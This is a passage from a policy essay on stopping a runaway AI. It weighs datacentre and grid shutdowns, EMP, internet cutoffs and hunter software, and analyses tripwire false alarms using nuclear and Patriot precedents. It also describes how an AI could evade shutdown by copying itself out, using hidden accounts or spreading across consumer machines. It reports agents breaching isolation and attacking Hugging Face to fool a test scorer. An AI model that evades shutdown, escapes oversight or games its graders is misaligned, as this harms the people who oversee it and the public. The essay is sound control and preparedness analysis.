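| 1 | Monitor the AI | Its developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
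| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the site | The datacentre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| 6 | Cut the site off from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

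Cutting the grid comes last because it is the least precise and most damaging response. Colgan and colleagues think it would be most useful in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous AI is running on hardware that officials can identify and its developer cannot shut it down. The rogue hacking agent in their example fits because it runs in a rented part of a datacentre at a known address. They place these cases in the middle because the first four responses would usually stop a weaker AI, while a stronger one might have moved to hardware elsewhere before the power went off.

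Some agents reportedly already seem able to move quickly to almost any device. If an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, cutting the power is unlikely to stop it. An agent with 500 gigabytes of files could send them out in about seven minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, or about 11 hours over a 100-megabit connection. Cutting the site's network first could therefore matter more than cutting its power, as long as the agent hasn't already sent a copy out.

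Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including trouble finding the AI, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Finding the AI is hard partly because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous AI are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the few that could have trained it.

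Nobody wrote American electricity law with such an emergency in mind. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing site that could hurt people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the agent could copy itself in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals, which would include the kill-switch bills, concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

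Legislators could fix some of this. A Texas law signed in 2025 allows power cuts to datacentres in emergencies, according to The Spokesman-Review. The law is meant to protect homes when electricity runs short, so it probably wouldn't cover a rogue AI while the grid had enough power. But it shows that a legislature can authorise disconnecting datacentres.

In May 2026 the US energy secretary used federal emergency powers to authorise PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, to have datacentres run their backup generators as a last resort when rolling blackouts threatened, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power*. The generators keep a datacentre's computers running while it is off the grid, so an order to stop an AI by cutting power would have to cover them too.

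### Backup power

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which datacentres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Datacentres in Virginia have switched quickly to backup power several times.

On 10 July 2024 a fault on a transmission line caused six dips in voltage within 82 seconds, none longer than 0.07 seconds. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by the body that sets North American grid standards, found that datacentres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched themselves to backup power. Batteries at such sites take over at once and last long enough for a generator to start. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

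Many of the datacentres also had controls that typically switch the whole site to backup power after about three disturbances in a minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours. Nobody had ordered the datacentres to disconnect, and grid operators had not expected it.

A larger transfer followed on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power after another line fault, the largest such transfer PJM has had. The customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*, cites Virginia's environment department as saying that after a substation fire in the summer of 2025, the datacentres the substation served used backup power for several days.

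Datacentres are better prepared for losing grid power than for any other emergency. E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* quotes the energy secretary's figure of 35 gigawatts of backup generators across the United States, about nine times the demand that left the grid in July 2026. Many sites keep a day or two of fuel and have contracts for more. To stop an AI by cutting grid power, officials would also have to block fuel deliveries and wait for the generators to run out, or get someone to turn them off.

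An operator willing to turn off the generators could shut down the servers instead. Grid disconnection is therefore most useful against an operator who refuses or has lost control, but in those cases the generators are also likely to keep running. Disconnection could still help by limiting how long the site can keep running while police or engineers get inside.

Some datacentres won't need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. On-site power can fail too. The gas turbines at a small off-grid datacentre in Virginia failed for 24 hours in July 2026, but the site kept running on diesel.

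All this weakens the case for a tripwire that attacks the grid. In the imagined case at the start, explosives destroy the transformers that feed the datacentres. Homes, traffic lights and many water pumps would lose power at once, while the AI's servers would run on backup generators for a day or more, and hospitals would compete with the datacentres for diesel. A smart AI could use that time to copy itself somewhere else. The designer could make the device also destroy the generators or the servers, but if the device can reach the servers, there is little reason to cut off everyone else's power.

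### Copies on ordinary computers

An AI that has left the datacentre is much harder to stop, mainly because nobody has a list of the places to look. If officials have a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each copy, and each search succeeds or fails independently, they have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all when there are ten copies. With a thousand copies, the chance falls to about 0.004 per cent.

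The tools for controlling small computers are also the least developed. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and their colleague David Abecassis rate how ready various controls are. They see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips or inspecting datacentres. They give monitoring or restricting consumer computers their lowest rating, which is for measures that lack even working prototypes. They hope to leave people's own machines alone, but say this may be impossible once sufficiently advanced models have spread.

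Spreading out would slow the AI down, though. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in four bits, fills 500 gigabytes. A top consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the AI would need 16 of them to hold one working copy. If those cards were in 16 homes and each step between them took a twentieth of a second, the copy would produce about one word-fragment every 0.8 seconds. A 1,000-word plan might take a quarter of an hour, whereas a datacentre could write it in less than a minute.

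An AI that lost the big datacentres could compensate by working on many plans at once, using a smaller version of itself, or renting better machines under false names. But the shutdown might still turn a fast, capable opponent into a slow one, even if every hidden copy survived, and that could give people weeks to search for the copies. How much this would help depends on whether the AI needs speed and scale to do harm, or only needs to survive until people restore service.

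Unlike a datacentre shutdown, a national blackout would turn off the hidden machines without anyone having to find them, except those with batteries, solar panels or generators. This is the best technical argument for attacking the grid itself. The argument fails if the AI has copies abroad, and even within the country the blackout would have to last until people had found and cleaned the hidden machines.

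### Three ways to reach an AI everywhere

A government could also try to stop an AI everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might do this on short notice. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thinks a local cutoff would be easy, is far more pessimistic about global ones. He assumes the AI is spreading worldwide and threatens an imminent catastrophe, because only such a threat could justify the damage these options would cause.

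A nuclear weapon exploding in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. Enough of these explosions might damage the computers an AI runs on or the systems that supply their power.

But a strong pulse covers a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Ordinary walls weaken the pulse, and large data center buildings may weaken it a lot. Nobody can know how a pulse would affect modern equipment without setting one off.

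The electromagnetic pulse may be more likely to disrupt the power grid, with its long wires, than the chips inside a datacentre, so it could be more likely to hurt people than to hurt the AI. Vermeer says that humans would have to be confident that it would hurt the AI more than them, since an AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover first. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and fire back. He concludes that the method may not be viable, and that officials who know where the AI is would do better to cut the power to those datacentres or that region.

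**Shutting down the internet** would be meant to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and coordinating the ones it had. Governments could interfere with the system that routes traffic between networks, disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables.

The internet has few central points to attack, because its builders designed it to survive failures. Shutting it down through the routing system would need the cooperation of most large backbone companies, many of them outside the United States. Disabling the naming system looks easier, because American organisations run most of its central servers and organisations in allied countries run the rest. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly,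 since the names exist for human convenience.

Physically disconnecting networks would be more robust, but it would have to cover over 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Closing only the busiest would slow traffic badly but not stop it. Vermeer says all three approaches would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise that work without the internet.

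Vermeer considers two types of specialised AI to use against a rogue AI. One, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

Both the vermin and the hunter would have to be as good at breaking into computers as the rogue AI. The vermin would also have to change themselves to keep ahead of the rogue AI's defences, and building an off switch into them would give it a weakness to exploit. The hunter poses a worse dilemma, because giving it enough independence to win might create a second rogue AI, while restricting it enough to keep it safe might make it lose. However, people could give the hunter whole datacentres, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen machines.

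Vermeer thinks such software is somewhat more likely to work than the other two options, although it remains highly speculative. If he is right, this counts against the doomsday tripwire, because people would lose their computing advantage if a blackout switched off the hunter's datacentres. Destroying the equipment would make that loss last for years.

He suggests combining the methods, for example by using the software first and then restricting the internet to keep the AI from returning. But he concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has already spread around the world, so governments should plan together before a crisis and focus mainly on prevention. His study doesn't consider cutting the power to particular datacentres, so his pessimistic conclusion doesn't apply to an AI that is still in one place.

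### Hours and days without power

The evidence about harm to people is better, because large blackouts have happened. The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, most of whom had it back within two days. The joint American and Canadian inquiry estimated US losses at $4 billion to $10 billion.

In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths in New York City during the blackout with the normal number for the season. They estimated that about 90 more people died than usual, an increase of 28 per cent. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the extra deaths were from disease. Those deaths are hard to link to the blackout, because a doctor who records a heart attack may not mention that the lifts and air conditioning had stopped.

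Spain and Portugal lost power at midday on 28 April 2025. Engineers had restored power to both countries' main transmission networks by early the next morning. News reports linked about eight deaths to the blackout, from causes such as generator fumes and the failure of a home breathing machine. A Spanish business federation put the economic loss at about €1.6 billion, and other estimates were more than twice that. The weather was mild and the blackout was short, so this is close to the best outcome for a blackout of that size.

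In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas froze gas wells and power stations, and more than four million homes and businesses lost power, some for several days. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from cold. BuzzFeed News analyzed deaths above the normal level and estimated the toll at about 700, with a range of roughly 400 to 1,000. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported estimated losses of $80 billion to $130 billion.

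State senator Phil King, a co-author of the Texas datacentre law, told a hearing that over 200 people died "because they lost their electricity," according to The Spokesman-Review. This is a little oversimplified, since the state's count includes road accidents and people might have died of cold even with power. But the outage clearly made the cold far more dangerous. A tripwire could also fire during a winter storm, and an AI that could choose when to provoke it would have no reason to avoid one.

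### Months without power

No large industrial country has been without electricity for months. The nearest measured case is Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria wrecked the grid in September 2017. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed about 3,300 households and found that they went without power for an average of 84 days in the last months of that year. The official death toll was at first 64, but researchers at George Washington University later estimated that 2,975 more people than usual had died by the following February.

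That was about 0.09 per cent of the island's 3.3 million people. The same rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. This comparison is crude and could err in either direction. The hurricane also destroyed homes, roads and water systems, which a tripwire would leave standing. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food, engineers and generators from a mainland that still had power, and tens of thousands of people left for it. If the whole mainland lost power, it would have no comparable source of help.

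The most frightening forecast is that nine in ten Americans could die within a year of losing power. It comes from a 2008 congressional hearing, where a congressman described a novel about an electromagnetic attack. William Graham, who chaired a commission on such attacks, replied that nobody had experience of such a loss, but that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, might survive in a basically rural economy. He was guessing from how people lived before electricity, and didn't model rationing, migration, foreign aid or repairs.

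The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, was much less alarmed. Its *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse and the Bulk Power System* (2019) found that an attack could black out several states but would probably destroy few large transformers, so recovery might resemble that from other big blackouts. The dispute is largely about how much equipment would survive. The institute's reassurance wouldn't apply to a tripwire that blows up transformers, because it would destroy the equipment the institute expected to survive.

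Forecasts for the same type of event range from a severe regional blackout to the deaths of most of the population. In the earlier break-even test, the device's value changed completely between one million deaths and 800 million, and the disputed forecasts cover much of that gap.

### Why a grid takes so long to restart

Engineers have to restart a dead grid in stages, because most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans, valves and control systems before they can generate their own. This process, called a black start, begins with a few hydroelectric plants, gas turbines or diesel generators that can start without outside power. These send power down a line to a larger station, which then starts and helps start the next one.

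When engineers restart a grid, they have to keep supply closely matched to demand at every moment. If they connect a whole city to one small plant, the grid's frequency falls and the plant shuts down to prevent damage. So they connect customers in blocks, which is hard because every fridge and heater in a cold house starts running at once when power returns. They build up several separate islands of power, synchronize them and join them. One mistake can black out an island and make the engineers start over.

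Spain could restart its grid within a day because its equipment was intact and it could draw power from France and Morocco. In Texas, the head of the grid operator said the whole system came within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of collapse in 2021. Restoring it after a collapse might have taken weeks. Nuclear reactors can need days to restart after an abrupt stop, and the batteries that run substation controls last only hours, so delay makes restoration harder.

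Destroying transformers could extend a power cut from days to years. A large transformer may weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build it for a particular site. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer in 2025 at 128 weeks, almost two and a half years, with factories already struggling to meet normal demand. Engineers could move spares and reroute some power, so most customers wouldn't wait that long. But a device that destroyed hundreds of transformers in one day would create a longer queue than the industry has ever faced, and transformer factories in the affected country would also lose power.

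For this reason, a tripwire that opened switches without damaging anything would harm people far less. To restore power, the operator would still need protected communications and crews who had practised a black start, and would have to be sure the AI could not interfere with the restart.

### Turning off the datacentres and leaving the lights on

A shutdown limited to datacentres would spare homes, water pumps and most hospital equipment. A shutdown could also stop training and leave existing services running, as OpenAI's two-week halt did after the Hugging Face breach.

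A country would first have to decide which datacentres to cut off. A building that holds AI chips, or the one next to it, may also hold bank records and an airline's booking system. The utility Dominion says, in slides published with Wharton's, that two clusters of datacentres in northern Virginia handle 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic. That figure is hard to check, but shutting down the area would clearly disrupt much more than AI.

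Recent accidents give some idea of how shutting down datacentres would affect people. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia datacentres disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites in several countries for much of a day. A month earlier, a battery fire at a government datacentre in South Korea took more than 600 public systems offline. Officials needed weeks to restore many of them, and some files civil servants had stored there had no backup. Neither incident was nearly as deadly as the Texas outage, but each involved only a small fraction of one country's computing.

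American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that disruption at AI datacentres could spread to other critical systems, and notes that demand for AI computing exceeds supply. A hospital whose AI provider went offline might not find another with spare capacity, and a general shutdown would leave no alternative providers. Nobody has measured how many deaths this might cause. Today most organisations could probably fall back on staff and older software, but they would work slowly and make mistakes.

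Abruptly shutting down datacentres could even endanger the grid, because power stations would suddenly be producing more electricity than anyone was using. In the July 2026 event, the first datacentres to disconnect pushed up the voltage, which caused others to disconnect about a minute later. Equipment and operators brought the voltage down, and PJM restored the balance of supply and demand within nine minutes. The 3,800 megawatts involved were only about 4 per cent of PJM's demand at the time. In Dominion's part of Virginia, datacentres account for 27 per cent of the previous record peak, so a device that cut them all off at once might cause the regional blackout its designers had tried to avoid. Operators could reduce this risk by shutting datacentres down in stages, but that would warn the AI.

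### A day without the internet

Estimates of the cost of an internet shutdown are based mostly on cases where governments blocked their own citizens' access. The research site Top10VPN put the worldwide cost of such shutdowns in 2024 at $7.69 billion. Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, which would be about $800 million a day for the United States.

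That is only about 1 per cent of what the American economy produces in a day, which seems much too low for a complete shutdown. Governments that block the internet often keep banks, ministries and large companies connected, and people put off some purchases until access returns. Neither would limit the losses if everything went down for a month.

In July 2022, a faulty update at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers for most of a day. Debit card payments failed across the country, and some people could not reach the emergency services. Other networks kept running, so many Canadians could borrow a phone or use a different carrier. A global network shutdown would leave no other carrier, and it would interrupt the ordering systems that keep food and medicine moving. After a few days, the harm to people might be closer to that of a blackout, but no one has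 measured an outage on that scale.

### Chances and costs compared

Nobody has tried to stop a runaway AI in any of these ways, so every entry in the middle column is a guess. Some of the costs have been measured, though "measured" here includes estimates that compare actual deaths with the normal number.

| Response | Chance of stopping the AI (all guesses) | Human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down one known datacentre, including its generators | High if the AI has no copies elsewhere, otherwise low | Usually small. Measured only for ordinary cloud failures |
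| Shut down all of a country's large AI datacentres | Fair against an AI that needs them; would slow one that had spread | Large economic losses and perhaps some deaths. Guessed |
| Black out a country for hours | Very low, because datacentres have backup power | From a few deaths to about a hundred, and billions of dollars. Measured in 2003 and 2025 |
| Black out a country for days | Low, rising as generators run out of fuel | Hundreds of deaths and about $100 billion. Measured in Texas alone |
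| Black out a country for months | Fair if every copy is in that country, low if not | About 3,000 deaths among 3.3 million people. Measured in Puerto Rico. For the United States, from hundreds of thousands to most of the population. Guessed |
| Shut down the global internet | Low; might slow the AI's spread | Billions of dollars a day at first, then possibly many deaths. Guessed from partial shutdowns |
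| Set off electromagnetic pulses worldwide | Low and very uncertain | Similar to months of blackout in many countries, with a risk of nuclear war. Guessed |
| Release software to fight the AI | Unknown; possibly the best chance against an AI that has spread | Small if it works, potentially catastrophic if it escapes control too. Guessed |

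## False alarms, errors and deliberate triggering

A blackout kills as many people when there is no runaway AI as when there is one. How often a doomsday tripwire would cause one needlessly depends on how often its sensors make mistakes, how rare real escapes are, and whether anyone wants to set it off deliberately.

### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose a runaway AI escapes once a century, and a detector that checks every hour catches 90 per cent of these escapes. When nothing is wrong, it raises a false alarm once in a million checks. At 8,760 checks a year, it would give about one false alarm every 114 years and one true alarm every 111 years. Despite the low false-alarm rate, only about half of its alarms would be real.

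Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The rarer the event, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If escapes happened once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, only about one alarm in eleven would be real. Checking more often also increases the share of false alarms. A detector that checked every minute, with the same error rate per check, would give a false alarm about every two years, and fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

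An even chance that the emergency is real may still be enough to justify some responses. In the earlier example, a $2 trillion blackout was worth ordering if that chance was above one in five. But in the break-even test, a device that would kill 800 million people if it fired had to misfire less than once in 2,000 years. The hourly detector would meet that standard only if it gave fewer than one false alarm in about 17.5 million checks.

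Testing could hardly prove that a detector misfires less than once in 2,000 years. If a test produces no misfires, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about three divided by the length of the test. They would therefore have to run one detector for about 6,000 years, or 100 detectors for 60 years, without a single misfire. There is also no collection of real escapes on which to check the 90 per cent figure.

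A government could reduce false triggers by arming the device only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union planned to do with Perimeter. If it armed the hourly detector for ten days a year, false triggers would fall to about one every 4,200 years. But an AI might escape when nobody thought there was a crisis, and unusual signals are most likely during a crisis.

### Two sensors out of three

Engineers often use several sensors and act only when most of them agree. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports an escape once in 1,000 checks. One sensor alone would then give almost nine false alarms a year. If the device fires only when at least two of three sensors agree, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a false trigger at each check is

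3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

where *p* is the error rate of one sensor. With *p* at one in 1,000, this comes to about three in a million.

Real sensors also share some causes of error, such as a faulty software update, a power surge or a solar storm. If only 5 per cent of each sensor's errors had a cause that affected all three at once, those shared errors alone would cause 50 false triggers in every million checks. Voting cannot remove them because all the sensors agree. Independent errors would bring the total to about 53 in a million, almost eighteen times as many as before.

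The table shows the effect of requiring more sensors to agree. Each sensor catches 90 per cent of real escapes, and the last column assumes that the sensors miss escapes independently.

| Sensors that must agree | False triggers if all errors are independent | False triggers if 5% of errors are shared | Real escapes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 26 a year | 25 a year | 99.9% |
| Two of three | One in 38 years | One in 26 months | 97.2% |
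| Three of three | One in 114,000 years | One in 27 months | 72.9% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree looks extremely safe if their errors are independent. If the sensors share a small proportion of their errors, this requirement adds only a month to the time between false triggers, while raising the proportion of real escapes missed from 3 to 27 per cent. A designer would do better to use sensors that work in different ways, such as a power meter, a network monitor and a person inspecting the site.

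Voting helps to catch escapes only if each sensor would catch more than half of them alone. If each caught 40 per cent, at least two out of three would catch only about 35 per cent of escapes. Misses can also have common causes. In Anthropic's test, for example, half of the simulated attacks got past its monitors in all ten runs. If each run had independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching an attack, only about one attack in 1,000 would have got past all ten. Three copies of such a monitor would be little better than one because they would tend to miss the same attacks.

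### Nuclear warnings that were false

Nuclear early-warning systems are the closest precedent, because their operators also watch for an event that has never happened. In a 1980 report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 151 serious false alarms in the American system over 18 months. Four led commanders to put bomber crews and missile units on higher alert. Officers dismissed the other 147 without raising the alert level, and a fully automated device would have had to recognize those false alarms without human help.

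On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning computers at the North American air defence headquarters. Screens there and at three other command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite crews, who saw no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes. Requiring the four command centres to agree would not have caught the error, because their screens all took the data from the same source.

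On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed missiles approaching, and bomber crews started their engines. The number of missiles shown kept changing and differed between command centres, and the sensors detected none. Engineers later traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip, which had put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov later said he had been far from certain. If he had passed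 on the warning, his superiors might still have waited for the radars, so his decision may not have been the only safeguard against war.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews. More sensors would not have prevented the alarm, because the rocket was real. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, and within minutes his officers saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Analysts disagree about how close he came to ordering a launch.

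People stopped all these escalations because they had a few minutes, another source of information and a reason to doubt the alarm. A tripwire could have a countdown and extra sensors. Petrov's reason for doubt, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, is harder to build in because it depends on knowing what the enemy would want, and a tripwire's designers have no comparable idea of how a runaway AI would begin.

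### A missile battery whose crew trusted it

Requiring a person to approve the response does not always prevent a mistaken one. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed.

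The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery also lacked the communications links its crew needed to check with headquarters. The crew believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired.

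Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in a war with up to 60 Patriot batteries. That gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a death. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war, so two of their eleven engagements were mistakes, an example of the base-rate problem.

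The officers in 1979 could call someone who was looking at different data, but the Patriot crew had only the computer's classification and very little time. An official able to override a doomsday tripwire could be in the Patriot crew's position if her only evidence came from the sensors that had set off the countdown.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest real case to what a tripwire should detect. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer for their cybersecurity test worked, so they could fool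 it.

The tripwire in the story at the start would not have gone off. It was set to trigger only if an AI copied itself onto rented servers and two shutdown orders failed. The agents ran commands on other companies' computers, but OpenAI didn't know it had anything to shut down during the attack, so it gave no shutdown order that could fail.

A broader trigger might fire whenever an AI gained administrator-level control of another company's systems. The agents met that condition by 12 July, but the device would still have needed a sensor that noticed. OpenAI gives this sequence of warnings and responses:

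| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported that something was probing many machines for open connections | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of an internal software server | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, took it offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
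| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, as it had not noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert reported unusual requests from internal accounts | Stopped the tests, then found evidence linking its agents to the attack |

A device triggered by the 27 June alert would have acted two weeks before the attack. But network probes are common, and this one came from a test in which agents were supposed to practise hacking. Like Petrov, the staff had a sensible explanation for the alarm, but they were wrong to let the test continue, which shows that human judgment can dismiss true alarms as well as false ones.

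Stopping the test on 27 June would have been right even if the staff had thought serious trouble unlikely, because little would have been lost. Destroying a power grid at any point in July would have been absurd. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and stole credentials, but nobody died. They also still depended on OpenAI's computers. When many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, the attack faded.

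It is harder to design a trigger that would not fire on July's events but would still fire on something worse. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one. A more dangerous escape could begin with the same network probes and stolen passwords. If the device fired only once the difference was clear, the AI might already have copies elsewhere.

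OpenAI's remedy is to make its small responses faster. It gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a real problem, and it is working on a system that would end a test if paged staff did not respond. If this dead man's switch fired by mistake, the company would lose only a test run.

### The outages of November 2026

Four months later, several large networks failed within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and that a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase had payment problems on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency had problems the next day. The government and the companies said they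 had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

A tripwire that fired when three major networks failed within a week would have gone off on 16 November. It would have blacked out the country because of a defective network fix at Microsoft, a fault in the FAA's equipment and a software bug at a bank.

A more sophisticated trigger might also have fired. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*, reports that the FAA's network received 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, and that the fault disrupted radar and radio at 17 of its 22 main control centres. A sensor could have classified this as an attack by fast software agents. A sensor that checked for AI near the failure would also have found some, because the FAA had extended an AI traffic tool to all 22 centres three days earlier. The transportation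 secretary said the tool had played no part in the failure.

On 16 November Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, repeated on television a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry that "SI", the administration's term for AI, had caused the failures. The head of the FAA had already said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related." *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon's Outage Chaos* (Neal, 2026) reports that on 30 November, 17 days after the flights stopped, the FAA's main communications contractor blamed two incompatible types of router. A ten-minute countdown would not have left enough time to identify the cause.

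Mullin, who would give the orders under the House kill-switch bill, did not call for a shutdown. The bill would also require him to consult two other officials. One of them, the director of national intelligence, said the security agency's network had failed because of urgent software repairs. AI had helped find the flaws that led to those repairs, so it contributed indirectly to the failure, but no system was out of control. Consulting other officials can help prevent false alarms, much as comparing several sensors does, provided the officials don't all rely on the same rumour.

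The repairs also show how sensors can fail together. A tripwire's computers would need security updates like any others. If engineers installed the same faulty update on all three sensors, all three could falsely signal an escape.

Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, a person familiar with the matter told Grantham-Philips and colleagues, but it was not clear who was responsible. Operators who had made their sensors less sensitive after a week of innocent failures might have missed the breach.

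### A rogue AI or a hostile state

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former officials, RAND analysts and other researchers played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was behind it until the second half, set a week later, when they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

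Before the players knew who was responsible for the attack, they found that the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks, which would be very hard to arrange while mobilising against China. Fear of further attacks made the players favour more aggressive action, even though they did not know whom to act against.

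Because the exercise withheld the attacker's identity, it can't show how long real investigators would need to find it. But it does show why identifying the attacker matters for an automatic device, which responds the same way to every attacker. Suppose such a cyberattack is nine times as likely to come from people as from a runaway AI. If a tripwire detected every such attack but couldn't tell who was behind it, nine out of ten of its activations would be mistakes. If China had launched the attack, the United States would have blacked itself out at the start of a war.

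The players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating datacentres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the United States could shut down such machines on a wide scale. A national blackout would not be a no-regret measure, because it would help a human attacker.

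### Setting the device off on purpose

The alarms so far have been accidental, but an attacker could also trigger the device deliberately. Low error rates offer no protection against this, because the attacker chooses the conditions under which the sensors fail.

A hostile state could use a tripwire to do far more damage than it could do directly. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours. If Ukraine had placed explosives under its transformers, the hackers would have needed only to feed the sensors false signs that an AI had escaped, and the blackout could have lasted for months. The victim might blame an AI and never look for a foreign government. A rival could also fake evidence of an American first strike to set off the automatic degradation that Patell and Guest describe.

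Criminals could threaten to set off the device unless they were paid. In May 2021 a gang locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The shutdown left motorists short of fuel, although the gang had not touched the pipeline's controls. With a tripwire, the protective response would be a national blackout, and the ransom demand could be much higher.

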